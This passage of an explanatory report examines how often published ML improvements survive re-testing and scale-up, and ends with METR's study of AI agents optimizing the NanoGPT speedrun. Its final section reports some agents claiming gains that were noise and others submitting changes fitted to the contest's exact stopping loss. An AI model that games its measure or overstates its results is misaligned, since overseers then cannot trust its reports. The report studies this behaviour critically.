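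Most variants did not meaningfully help. Those that did were mainly small changes such as a new activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), changes that added parameters or slowed training, or methods that researchers had first developed in the same codebase. To check for bugs, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new code was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of one failed variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the plain Transformer's 2.182. Narang and colleagues concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the code around them.

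The experiment by Ning and colleagues supports this on a small scale. On tasks with small tables of data, programs that faithfully followed the same idea typically differed by about one accuracy point, while between 69% and 83% of programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the Transformer audit at Tencent with newer modifications, using models of 1.2 billion parameters. Of the 19 modifications they tested, six scored clearly above the baseline in average accuracy on twelve benchmarks, six scored clearly below it, and seven were indistinguishable from it. Two gains remained after a Bonferroni correction, and one of those two methods then failed to train at three billion parameters. The other, Softpick, sets the weakest connections between tokens to zero and gained 0.9 points.

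Even Softpick's gain is less certain than this sounds, because the noise estimate behind the correction came from three baseline runs. When Zhao and colleagues compared three Softpick runs with those three, the *p*-value was 0.005, above the 0.0026 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons.

These shared-codebase audits can also reject good ideas. One modification that Zhao and colleagues tested, HyperConnections, gives a model several parallel streams of information between layers. It scored two points below the baseline, but the test left out the part of the method that mixes the streams on their way into each layer, because the shared code could not support it.

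Both Transformer audits also kept nearly all settings fixed. Narang and colleagues argued that a useful change should work without special tuning. Wen and colleagues disagree, at least for optimizers, because even similar methods can need very different settings. For instance, the best weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Shared settings usually favour the older method, since people chose them for it. The success rates in the Transformer audits are therefore probably lower than a developer who is willing to retune would get.

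### Too few seeds

Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times on the cheetah task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the averages differed enough to make the groups look like different algorithms (*p* = 0.0016). The paper shows only one of the 126 possible splits, so the result proves that this can happen but not how often. This possibility matters because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

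New seeds don't average out the noise from tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing a full procedure, which searches for new settings before every run, with a shortcut that searches once and reuses the result. A hundred results took 1,070 hours with the full procedure and 21 with the shortcut. When the shortcut runs differed only in their starting parameters, a hundred of them gave an estimate no more precise than about two full runs would. When the runs also differed in data order and in how the data was divided into training and test sets, a hundred were as precise as between two and a hundred full runs, depending on the task, without extra compute.

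Sahu and Pandey found the same weakness in their own work in 2026. Their agent, which operates websites, kept failing to click a filter for remote jobs on a copy of a job site because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. An earlier draft reported that four attempts to fix this by training had produced 0 successes out of 14, and concluded that training could not fix it. They then ran the same training update with five seeds and tested each trained agent on new examples. The agents clicked correctly 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time, compared with 5% before training. Because results varied so much between seeds, the original zero was not good evidence that training could not work.

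They also withdrew a second claim. In one run, the agent's success rate on another measure had risen smoothly from 47% to 82% as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. Averaged over three different draws of the training data, the rates were 44%, 25% and 40%, with no upward trend. They calculate that five runs or fewer are enough to show that this kind of training has an effect, but that telling apart two of their noisier tasks, whose success rates differ by 18 points, would take about 46 runs each.

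The "0 of 14" result is unusual among these cases because the error hid a real improvement. Most audits start from published successes, so they miss ideas that researchers abandoned after an unlucky run. An automated researcher that drops an idea after one failure could discard many real improvements without anyone noticing.

### Too few benchmarks

An algorithm that ranks first on one task can rank last on another. Of the four reinforcement learning algorithms that Henderson and colleagues compared, DDPG had the highest average score and TRPO the lowest on the cheetah task, but the order reversed on the one-legged hopper task. A researcher could have made DDPG look best, without misreporting any number, by reporting only the cheetah task. Scores can also be misleading. In a swimming task, an algorithm could earn a respectable score of about 130 by making the robot curl up and flail instead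 of swimming.

An automated search had chosen the NAS design for its performance on Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues tuned all three designs on another text collection, WikiText-2, NAS scored 69.8 against 65.9 for the LSTM, a much larger gap than on Penn Treebank. They suspected that the search had overfitted to Penn Treebank, though they tested only a one-layer version of NAS.

Validation loss can fail in the same way. Sigmoid attention changes how a Transformer decides which earlier tokens matter. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. Another attention change, SSMax, had a loss 3.0% higher and accuracy six points lower. This mismatch appeared mainly in changes to the output of attention. For other changes, a higher loss predicted the drop in accuracy fairly well. A screening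 run that records only loss is therefore less reliable for changes to attention's output.

To guard against overfitting, AlgoPerf also requires entrants to train successfully on altered versions of its tasks. The choice of tasks still matters a lot, since the overall winner was fastest on only two of the eight and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation.

### What the audits cost

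| Audit | What the researchers re-ran | Compute or runs |
|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | 3 network designs on 3 datasets | About 1,500 tuning trials for a single LSTM |
| Bouthillier and colleagues | 5 standard tasks | 6.4 GPU-years to compare ways of repeating runs |
| Narang and colleagues | About 50 Transformer variants | Nearly 3 trillion training tokens |
| Kasimbeg and colleagues | 15 training algorithms and 2 baselines | 4,270 runs, about 394,000 GPU-hours |
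| Zhao and colleagues | 19 Transformer modifications | About 3,300 accelerator-hours at 1.2 billion parameters, plus larger runs |
| Sahu and Pandey | Their own training method on 3 tasks | 72 runs to find where the variation came from |

The figures for Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues are estimates from the number and length of their runs. Hours on different chips are not directly comparable, and AlgoPerf used an older GPU. But the audits clearly differ in how much compute they used to test each claim. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran each entry that allowed tuning 350 times, with five settings, five repeats and 14 tasks including the altered ones, which took about 28,000 GPU-hours per entry. Zhao and colleagues ran most modifications once, using 128 accelerator-hours for each.

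Zhao and colleagues used less compute, but four of the six apparent gains they found rest on a single seed each. Running three seeds for each of those four would have taken eight more runs, or roughly 1,000 accelerator-hours, which was more than the study's compute budget allowed. AlgoPerf's results address a broader question more reliably, but only for a handful of algorithms. An automated researcher that tested every promising change as thoroughly as AlgoPerf does would need hundreds of runs per change, mostly for tuning, repeats and additional tasks.

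### What survived

Some of the improvements were real and are now standard. In the audit by Narang and colleagues, the SwiGLU activation function lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without slowing training much. RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network at a stable size, lowered it from 1.838 to 1.821 and made training about 5% faster. Zhao and colleagues built both into their baseline because that design is common to model families such as Llama and Qwen. Newer ideas must therefore beat a baseline that already contains earlier improvements, which is one reason to expect success rates to fall even if researchers' ideas are as good as before.

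Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also did well in the 2021 audit, and developers now use them for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3. The Transformer replaced the LSTM soon after Melis and colleagues found that a re-tuned LSTM beat newer architectures, so an old method that wins a re-test can still lose to a better idea. Kasimbeg and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both found real speedups from optimizers that adjust whole matrices of parameters together, such as Shampoo and Muon.

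Some published improvements therefore hold up when re-tested, but most do not. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful gains among the more than 40 modifications in the 2021 audit, and found one or two among their own 19. AlgoPerf's rate was higher, at six of 15 entries, but its entrants had chosen to compete. These figures are rough, since Zhao and colleagues picked their modifications to cover the main types of change rather than at random. A laboratory testing architecture ideas from published papers, with a hit rate similar to the first two, would need about ten confirmation tests for each improvement. One success can still justify many failed tests, because the laboratory can use it in every later model.

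These audits can't show how often AI companies adopt false gains. They cover published claims, many of which came from researchers with little compute and a reason to report success. Companies test changes privately and in stages, and they usually don't publish the ones that fail. They can also avoid some causes of failure because a change only has to work in their own codebase, against their own well-tuned baseline, so a method that helps only at Google is still an improvement for Google. But a company's baseline already includes the easy gains, and the remaining ones are smaller and harder to tell from noise. The audits also used models of at most a few billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies sell.

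## Whether gains found in small runs hold in large ones

A company that wants to know whether a change will help a very large model usually tests it on small ones and extrapolates. The prediction can be wrong because some changes help less as models grow and others help only once models are large.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) sets out the method that the company used to design a model with about 35 billion active parameters, the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. Researchers train the baseline at several sizes, keeping the model's proportions and the number of training tokens per active parameter fixed. Microsoft AI calls this series a scaling ladder. The researchers then fit a curve to the losses:

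*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *E*

Here *C* is the compute used in a run, and *E* is the loss that remains however large *C* gets, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as *C* grows.

The researchers then train the candidate, which reaches a loss *L*′ with compute *C*′. They use the fitted curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to reach *L*′, and divide that by *C*′ to get the compute-equivalent gain. Microsoft AI measures this gain at several sizes to see whether it grows or shrinks, because it finds that the benefits of new ideas often diminish as compute increases.

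Whether a gain holds in large runs depends on how one counts compute. Microsoft AI compared its design with one that used mixture-of-experts layers throughout. The alternative had a gain of 1.03 when compute was measured in arithmetic operations, but 0.82 when it was measured in training time on the company's own chips and software, so the company kept its design.

That comparison used models with 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters. If each was trained on about 150 tokens per active parameter, which is typical of the company's architecture tests, the largest run used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. The main run used roughly a thousand times as much compute as the largest of these runs, so the extrapolation covered a much wider range than the data.

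### How a small error changes the verdict

Suppose the baseline's loss above the floor is *C*^(−0.100), where *C* is compute in units of the smallest run. Candidate A's is 0.97 × *C*^(−0.096), which starts 3% lower but falls more slowly, so A loses its lead over the baseline at about 2,000 units, when 0.97 × *C*^0.004 = 1. Candidate B's is 1.10 × *C*^(−0.110), which starts 10% higher but falls faster, so B overtakes the baseline at about 14,000 units, when 1.10 × *C*^(−0.010) = 1.

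With an exponent of 0.1, getting the loss 1% closer to its floor has the same effect as using about 10% more compute. A candidate with loss *a* × *C*^(−β) has a gain of *a*^(−10) × *C*^(10β − 1), which gives the figures below.

| Compute of the run | A's loss against baseline | A's gain | B's loss against baseline | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% lower | 1.36 | 10.0% higher | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.2% lower | 1.13 | 5.0% higher | 0.61 |
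| 10,000 | 0.6% higher | 0.94 | 0.3% higher | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% higher | 0.78 | 4.2% lower | 1.53 |

A laboratory that tested only at the smallest size would adopt A and reject B, and both choices would be wrong if its main run were a million times larger.

A laboratory that tested at sizes 1, 10 and 100 would see A's lead shrinking and could extrapolate, but the result would depend on the third decimal place of A's exponent. A would keep its lead up to about 26,000 units if its exponent were 0.097 instead of 0.096, but only up to about 440 if it were 0.095. If the loss above the floor varied by 0.5% from run to run, and the laboratory ran each method once at each size, the estimated difference between the two exponents would have a standard error of about 0.002, half the true difference. The laboratory would then predict about a third of the time that A is still ahead at 10,000 units,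 although A is slightly behind at that size.

Five runs per method at each size would lower that error rate to about 18% and use 1,110 units of compute in total. Training A and the baseline once each at 10,000 units would have about the same error rate but use 20,000 units. So if the losses follow the fitted curve, extrapolation is as reliable as a direct test and needs about one eighteenth of the compute. The direct test's only advantage is that it does not assume the curve keeps its shape.

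Conclusions drawn from small runs have failed to hold in larger ones before. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fitted curves to conclude that most extra compute should go to a larger model rather than more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later work traced the error to models that were too small, a parameter count that left out the embeddings, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. They calculate that the two recipes differ little in the range that the 2020 study covered, but that by 2023 the newer one needed 3.7 times less compute for a typical notable model.

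### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, and these accounted for a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to less than 100.

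They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each type. As compute increased, loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grew as loss fell, from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. At the compute levels of 2017, it was about 77. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

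At 1.3 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of training), a typical amount of computation for training a notable model in 2023, the extended curves give a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla recipe and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from two old ones, whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models.

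The total gain is very uncertain. It ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. An earlier version put the gain at over 20,000-fold for runs of 10^23 FLOPs, and Epoch AI objected that the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that. Epoch AI also argues that better training data explains part of the progress, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

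The study also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, such as rotary position encodings. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same. But candidate A and the baseline above differ by the same amount. If the difference between the two Transformers is real, the modern recipe's gain would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues think imperfect tuning is a larger source of error, so their data are not precise enough to establish whether such a small difference is real.

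The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the gains measured individually. For the four improvements, that product was 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one part from a recipe built around it does more harm than removing all the parts together, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

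### The XLab study

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), addressed the same question more directly. It called an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute.

Relying mostly on published results, the team classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Sparse attention lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory when the model is in use, because the attention heads, which run in parallel, share some of their stored data. The team classed layer normalization, rotary position encodings and FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on GPUs,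 as compute-independent. It estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, but only about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary encodings.

The team then tested most of these changes on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 training steps each.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
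|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encodings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the results fit their two categories. Josephson drew a stronger conclusion from an earlier version of the work, which used a single model of 165 million parameters. He estimated that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and argued that developing and confirming them took large amounts of compute. If he is right, rapid progress through software alone would be harder.

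The experiments give this conclusion little support. The two models differ in size by a factor of only about two, which is a very short range for detecting a trend. The "compute-independent" changes lost much of their gain over that range, so they don't fit the definition well. The figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with the study's method. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and the baseline 3.542, so sparse attention should have a gain above 1, yet the study reports 0.96. The team also didn't test the Transformer against an older design or test mixture-of-experts models, although these two changes make up most of the historical gain in the study's argument.

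### Whether the large gains were visible in small runs

The main objection to Josephson's conclusion is that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention at tiny scale. The base Transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs to train, which one H100 GPU could do today in about an hour. Microsoft AI's main run used about two million times as much. Critics accept that the gains are larger in big models, but argue that what matters for automated research is whether small runs can predict a large gain, even if the gain in the small runs is modest or negative. An agent could measure a candidate at several small sizes, see that its loss falls faster with size than the baseline's, and adopt it without training a large model.

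The critics also say that multi-query attention is a poor example of a gain that only large runs reveal. It is meant to make a finished model run faster and use less memory, but the XLab tests measured only training loss. The memory saving can be calculated, since 32 heads that share one set of stored data need one thirty-second as much storage at any model size. Researchers could have predicted in 2019 that this saving would matter more as models grew larger and documents grew longer. Sanderson and colleagues themselves acknowledge that researchers often discover compute-dependent advances in smaller experiments.

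Other evidence also favours the critics. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or with eight H100 GPUs. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, took three days on eight older GPUs. A laboratory in 2017 with the same data would have seen the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grow from 7.9 to 29 as the Transformer's compute rose about 27-fold.

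Still, the innovations in Barnett's list, like the Transformer, are known successes, so they can't show how many other ideas looked just as promising in small runs and then failed. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Critics also cite OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but that was a prediction for one recipe. To choose between two recipes, a laboratory has to predict the difference between them, and a 1% error that is harmless when predicting one recipe's performance can make the worse of two recipes look better.

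Whether small runs can confirm an improvement depends on its size. The exponents of the Transformer and the LSTM differ by 0.026, which is easy to see in small experiments. Most changes to a modern recipe probably shift the exponent by a few thousandths at most. To detect these, a laboratory has to choose between repeating small runs many times and doing a few bigger ones. Josephson expects companies to settle most such questions in runs on dozens or hundreds of H100s. He points out that these are small only compared with frontier runs, and that most outside researchers could not afford them.

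Even if small runs perfectly predicted the results of large ones, a fixed supply of compute could slow a laboratory's progress. If most past gains came from improvements whose benefits increase with scale, those gains grew because developers kept training larger models. Automated researchers who could not do the same would have to find new improvements just to keep up the old pace.

### Muon, from a speed contest to very large models

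The Muon optimizer is the best-documented recent case of an idea that went from tiny runs to some of the largest models. Unlike AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together. It averages recent gradients, which show how to change the parameters to reduce the loss, into a matrix *U*Σ*V*^T, where Σ holds the strength of the update in each direction. Muon drops Σ and uses *UV*^T, so that a few directions don't dominate the update. It approximates *UV*^T with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, and uses AdamW for embeddings and other parameters that don't form hidden-layer matrices.

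Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to the Muon package's documentation, it improved the record by a factor of 1.35, and it was later used to train a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 with $175 of compute. Because the experiments cost so little, many people could try refinements, and competitors cut the record from 45 minutes to just over two.

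Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that the company added weight decay in the same form as AdamW's and adjusted the size of the updates.

The second change was necessary because an *m* × *n* matrix of the form *UV*^T has entries with a typical size of 1/√max(*m*, *n*), so the entries of a larger matrix are smaller. *MeqMuon* (2026) explains that Moonshot multiplied the update by √max(*m*, *n*) to cancel this effect, and then by 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates. Kimi K2 also used 0.2, and DeepSeek-V4 used 0.18. Because the updates are then about the same size as AdamW's, engineers can start from learning rates that already work for AdamW.

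Training Moonshot's Moonlight took about 10^23 FLOPs. At the speed of Hugging Face's $175 screening run, that is about 110,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost roughly $200,000, more than a thousand times as much as the screening run. Like most large tests, it produced a usable model as well as evidence about the optimizer.

Larger models caused engineering problems that the speedrun could not reveal. Developers split each matrix of a large model across many GPUs, but Muon needs the whole matrix to compute an update. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical estimate that Muon would add only about 0.5% to the compute of a training run as large as the largest one for Llama 3. This estimate assumes that GPUs never repeat each other's work, but existing implementations could not avoid some repetition. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA solved this by giving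 each GPU complete layers to update.

Khona and colleagues also compared Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, with AdamW in models with 3 billion to 8 billion active parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Training 8 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, or roughly 50,000 GPU-hours at Hugging Face's speed, so one run with each of the three optimizers would take about 150,000 GPU-hours. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. Their advantage was clearest with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Developers want such batches because they let more GPUs work on each step, but there is little reason to use them in a small experiment on a few GPUs. SOAP had to be modified first because its standard version produced sudden jumps in the loss at large batch sizes.

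Muon is better than AdamW in large models, but its compute-equivalent gain there is still unclear. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needed about half of AdamW's FLOPs at every size tested, and that the gain grew slightly with size. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and found that the gain shrank from about 1.3 to 1.1 as models grew. Khona and colleagues matched the size of the updates across optimizers to make their learning rates comparable. This is fairer than reusing one learning rate, but it is not a full search for each optimizer's best settings, so part of Muon's lead in their tests could come from differences in tuning.

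It is also unclear whether a better optimizer changes the exponent of the loss curve or only shifts the curve. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in exponent between AdamW and SGD, a simpler and older optimizer. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found that Muon's loss fell faster than SGD's as training data increased, in a model of about 100 million parameters. That study held the batch size fixed and did not include AdamW, so it can't show whether Muon's advantage over AdamW would grow with scale.

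### Making small runs more predictive

A recent refinement of Muon shows how the effect of tuning can be mistaken for an effect of scale. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reported that Muon trains models much faster if the weight decay weakens along with the learning rate towards the end of training. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) repeated the comparison on three small models with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. In the smallest model, the refinement had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52 when both methods used the same settings, and 1.03 after Xin tuned both.

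The remaining advantage grew with model size, from 0.0036 bits per byte of text in the smallest model to 0.0051 in the largest, while the advantage with shared settings fell from 0.035 to 0.024. A laboratory that used only shared settings would have greatly overestimated the gain and concluded that it shrank with scale, when it apparently grew. But Xin trained the two larger sizes with one seed per setting, so the growth is only weakly established, and the whole study ran on a single, fairly old GPU.

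Tuning each method at every size is practical for small models but takes too much compute for large ones, so researchers look for rules that carry settings from one size to another. A widely used one is maximal update parametrization, or μP. In AdamW, each entry of a matrix changes by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the matrix. Each output of a layer of width *n* sums *n* such changes, which tend to add up rather than cancel, so the output changes by about η*n*. A learning rate that works at width 256 would therefore change the outputs of a layer of width 4,096 about 16 times as much. μP divides the learning rate of hidden layers by the width, and rescales the initial parameters and the output layer to match, so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow model should be nearly right for a wide one.

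Matching Muon's update size to AdamW's lets a developer reuse AdamW's learning rate for Muon at the same model size, but the effect of an update on a layer's output still grows with width. The developer has to correct for that separately, by using μP or fitting a trend.

Fitting a trend means finding the best setting at several small sizes and extrapolating to larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues did this for learning rates, testing eight values at each of 11 widths with 5% of the full token budget per trial. Xin tested the approach on three models, using the two smaller ones to predict the best product of learning rate and weight decay for the largest. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, even though they covered only a fourfold increase in active parameters. Using them raised the loss by 0.0014 for the baseline and 0.0020 for the refinement, which is large compared with the 0.0051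 difference between the two methods.

Small models are also more informative if the ladder changes as little as possible besides model size. Xin followed a rule from Microsoft AI's later work and kept the number of times a model sees each document the same at every size. Otherwise a small model might see every document once and a large one four times, and the best weight decay would change for that reason alone. Microsoft AI keeps the number of training tokens per active parameter constant within each test, but uses 100 to 200 in most architecture tests and 500 to 1,000 in its main runs. A design that does best at 150 tokens per parameter therefore has to remain better with both a larger model and longer training.

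The choice of measure also affects how well small runs predict large ones. Microsoft AI avoids multiple-choice benchmarks in its pretraining tests because models learn to handle that format only at a surprisingly large scale. A small model may have learned the answer but fail to pick the right letter, so a real gain in knowledge would not show. The company instead measures loss on nearly 40 private sets of text, such as worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems, and combines the results using fixed weights, with code making up half the total. Loss changes smoothly with scale, which makes it easier to extrapolate. But Zhao and colleagues found that, for changes to attention, loss can miss a large drop in accuracy.

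### Reinforcement learning

Extrapolating from small runs is less reliable for reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to reason and write code after pretraining. Even a tiny model gets a useful signal from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may get none until an attempt succeeds. If a small model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts at each problem, it receives a reward on about 0.16% of the problems. A larger model that succeeds once in ten attempts receives a reward on about 81% of them with the same number of attempts. An improved training method could therefore work well for the larger model but show little or no gain in the small one, which has almost no successes to learn from.

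Epoch AI thinks reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2. A small model would get more rewards on easier problems, but the experiment would then test a different task, and a laboratory would still need to show that the result carries over.

There is some regularity in how scores rise with training. Microsoft AI reports that its model's scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training over thousands of steps. Epoch AI also points to a 2025 study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, so the size of the improvement would depend on scale. But developers publish little about the compute they use after pretraining, so outside researchers can't fit curves across many models as they have for pretraining. A laboratory can still run its own series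 of experiments at increasing scale, but each must start from a pretrained model capable enough to earn rewards, which sets a minimum size for the experiment.

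## Experiments with automated researchers on fast, fixed measures

Checking is easiest to automate when a program can score every idea within minutes on a fixed measure. Training a very small language model comes close to meeting these conditions, and since 2025 several groups have had AI agents work on such tasks. Confirming a gain on these tasks takes so little compute that other limits on the agents become visible.

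### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known of these tasks is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced the Muon optimizer. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a 124-million-parameter model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample as quickly as possible. They may change the architecture, the optimizer, the settings and how the code uses the hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and brought the time below two minutes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, credits four of the recent records to AI agents.

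Machines differ slightly in speed, so a contestant re-runs the current record on the same machine as the new version and reports the difference. In one recent case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's re-run took 86.74 seconds and the new version took 86.22. The maintainer, who decides which changes enter the shared code, checked the saving of 0.52 seconds and subtracted it from the official record to set a new one of 85.58 seconds. The new version must also reach the target loss reliably, since a lucky seed could get it there early.

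Repeating runs is cheap at this size. An 85-second speedrun on eight GPUs uses 0.19 GPU-hours, so 40 repeats use about 7.6 GPU-hours, or about $15 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus some set-up time. One of Hugging Face's screening runs used as much GPU time as about 1,500 speedruns.

### METR's test of six agents

In a study published in July 2026, METR started six models from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and took 85.56 seconds. Each model worked without human help for up to five days and could spend up to $10,000 on model use and GPU time combined. Each had four machines with eight H100s apiece, so it could run many experiments at once. In earlier trials, agents with a single machine waited longer for results and seemed slightly less ambitious.

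The agents could score a version as often as they liked. METR told them to explore with a few runs and confirm promising versions with eight. By the sample-size formula given earlier, eight runs per method reliably detect only gains of at least 1.8 times the run-to-run standard deviation. After the agents finished, METR re-ran every version they had claimed as progress, along with the three best versions from each $500 of spending, at least 40 times each. Forty runs per method reliably detect gains of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

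GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had reported progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point. They had been selecting changes that scored well because of noise, and this winner's curse looked like steady improvement because each agent's log kept the best score so far. The other four models made real gains. GPT-5.5's was about 1% and Opus 4.8's about 1.5%, roughly what one or two human records achieve. The gains measured for the individual changes in these two runs add up to about 1.65% and 1.95%, so even the best agents' scores were too high, though some of the shortfall may come from overlap between changes rather than noise.

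METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept. The table lists the largest ones.

| Model | Change | Gain before re-testing | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Train for 1,390 planned steps instead of 1,450, and give the last stage a larger share of them | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Let some layers look back over less text in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
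| Opus 4.8 | Keep training past the planned end until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's recent values before the final check | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some of the largest layers once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load the training text faster | 0.4% | Accept, good |

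Both rejected changes depend on knowing the exact loss at which the clock stops. They do shorten the speedrun, however many times it is repeated, but they would be of no use to a company training a new model, which has no such target. The maintainer thought freezing layers late in training was a reasonable idea in itself, but that the agent had fitted it too closely to the target.

He judged about 70% of the ideas fit to merge, but they accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the speedups were roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would do little for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, largely different combinations of a few settings. The idea he liked best, the faster data loader, came instead from an agent measuring how long each training step took and looking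 for the cause of the delay.

In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went to experiments. By contrast, two human contestants METR interviewed, who had 25 records between them, had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total. If each record took 24 hours of work, the average for the six records METR asked about, their time was worth about $90,000 at $150 an hour, and compute made up less than a tenth of the combined cost. METR attributes much of this difference to its own set-up, because the agents had 32 GPUs available at all times and ran many wasteful experiments.

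### The expenditure horizon

To compare agents with people, METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below the horizon the agent is better value, and above it the human is. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to speed up the speedrun by 1%, which it rounds to $2,500. If an agent gains *g*(*B*) percent with a budget of *B* dollars, its horizon is the value of *B* at which

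*g*(*B*) = *B*/2,500

The horizon is $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which corresponds to a gain of 1.3%, and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, which corresponds to 0.9%. People would gain about 4% with the whole $10,000 at this rate. The agents fall behind because their returns diminish. The better models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, while METR found that people's cost per 1% had stayed about the same over more than 60 records.

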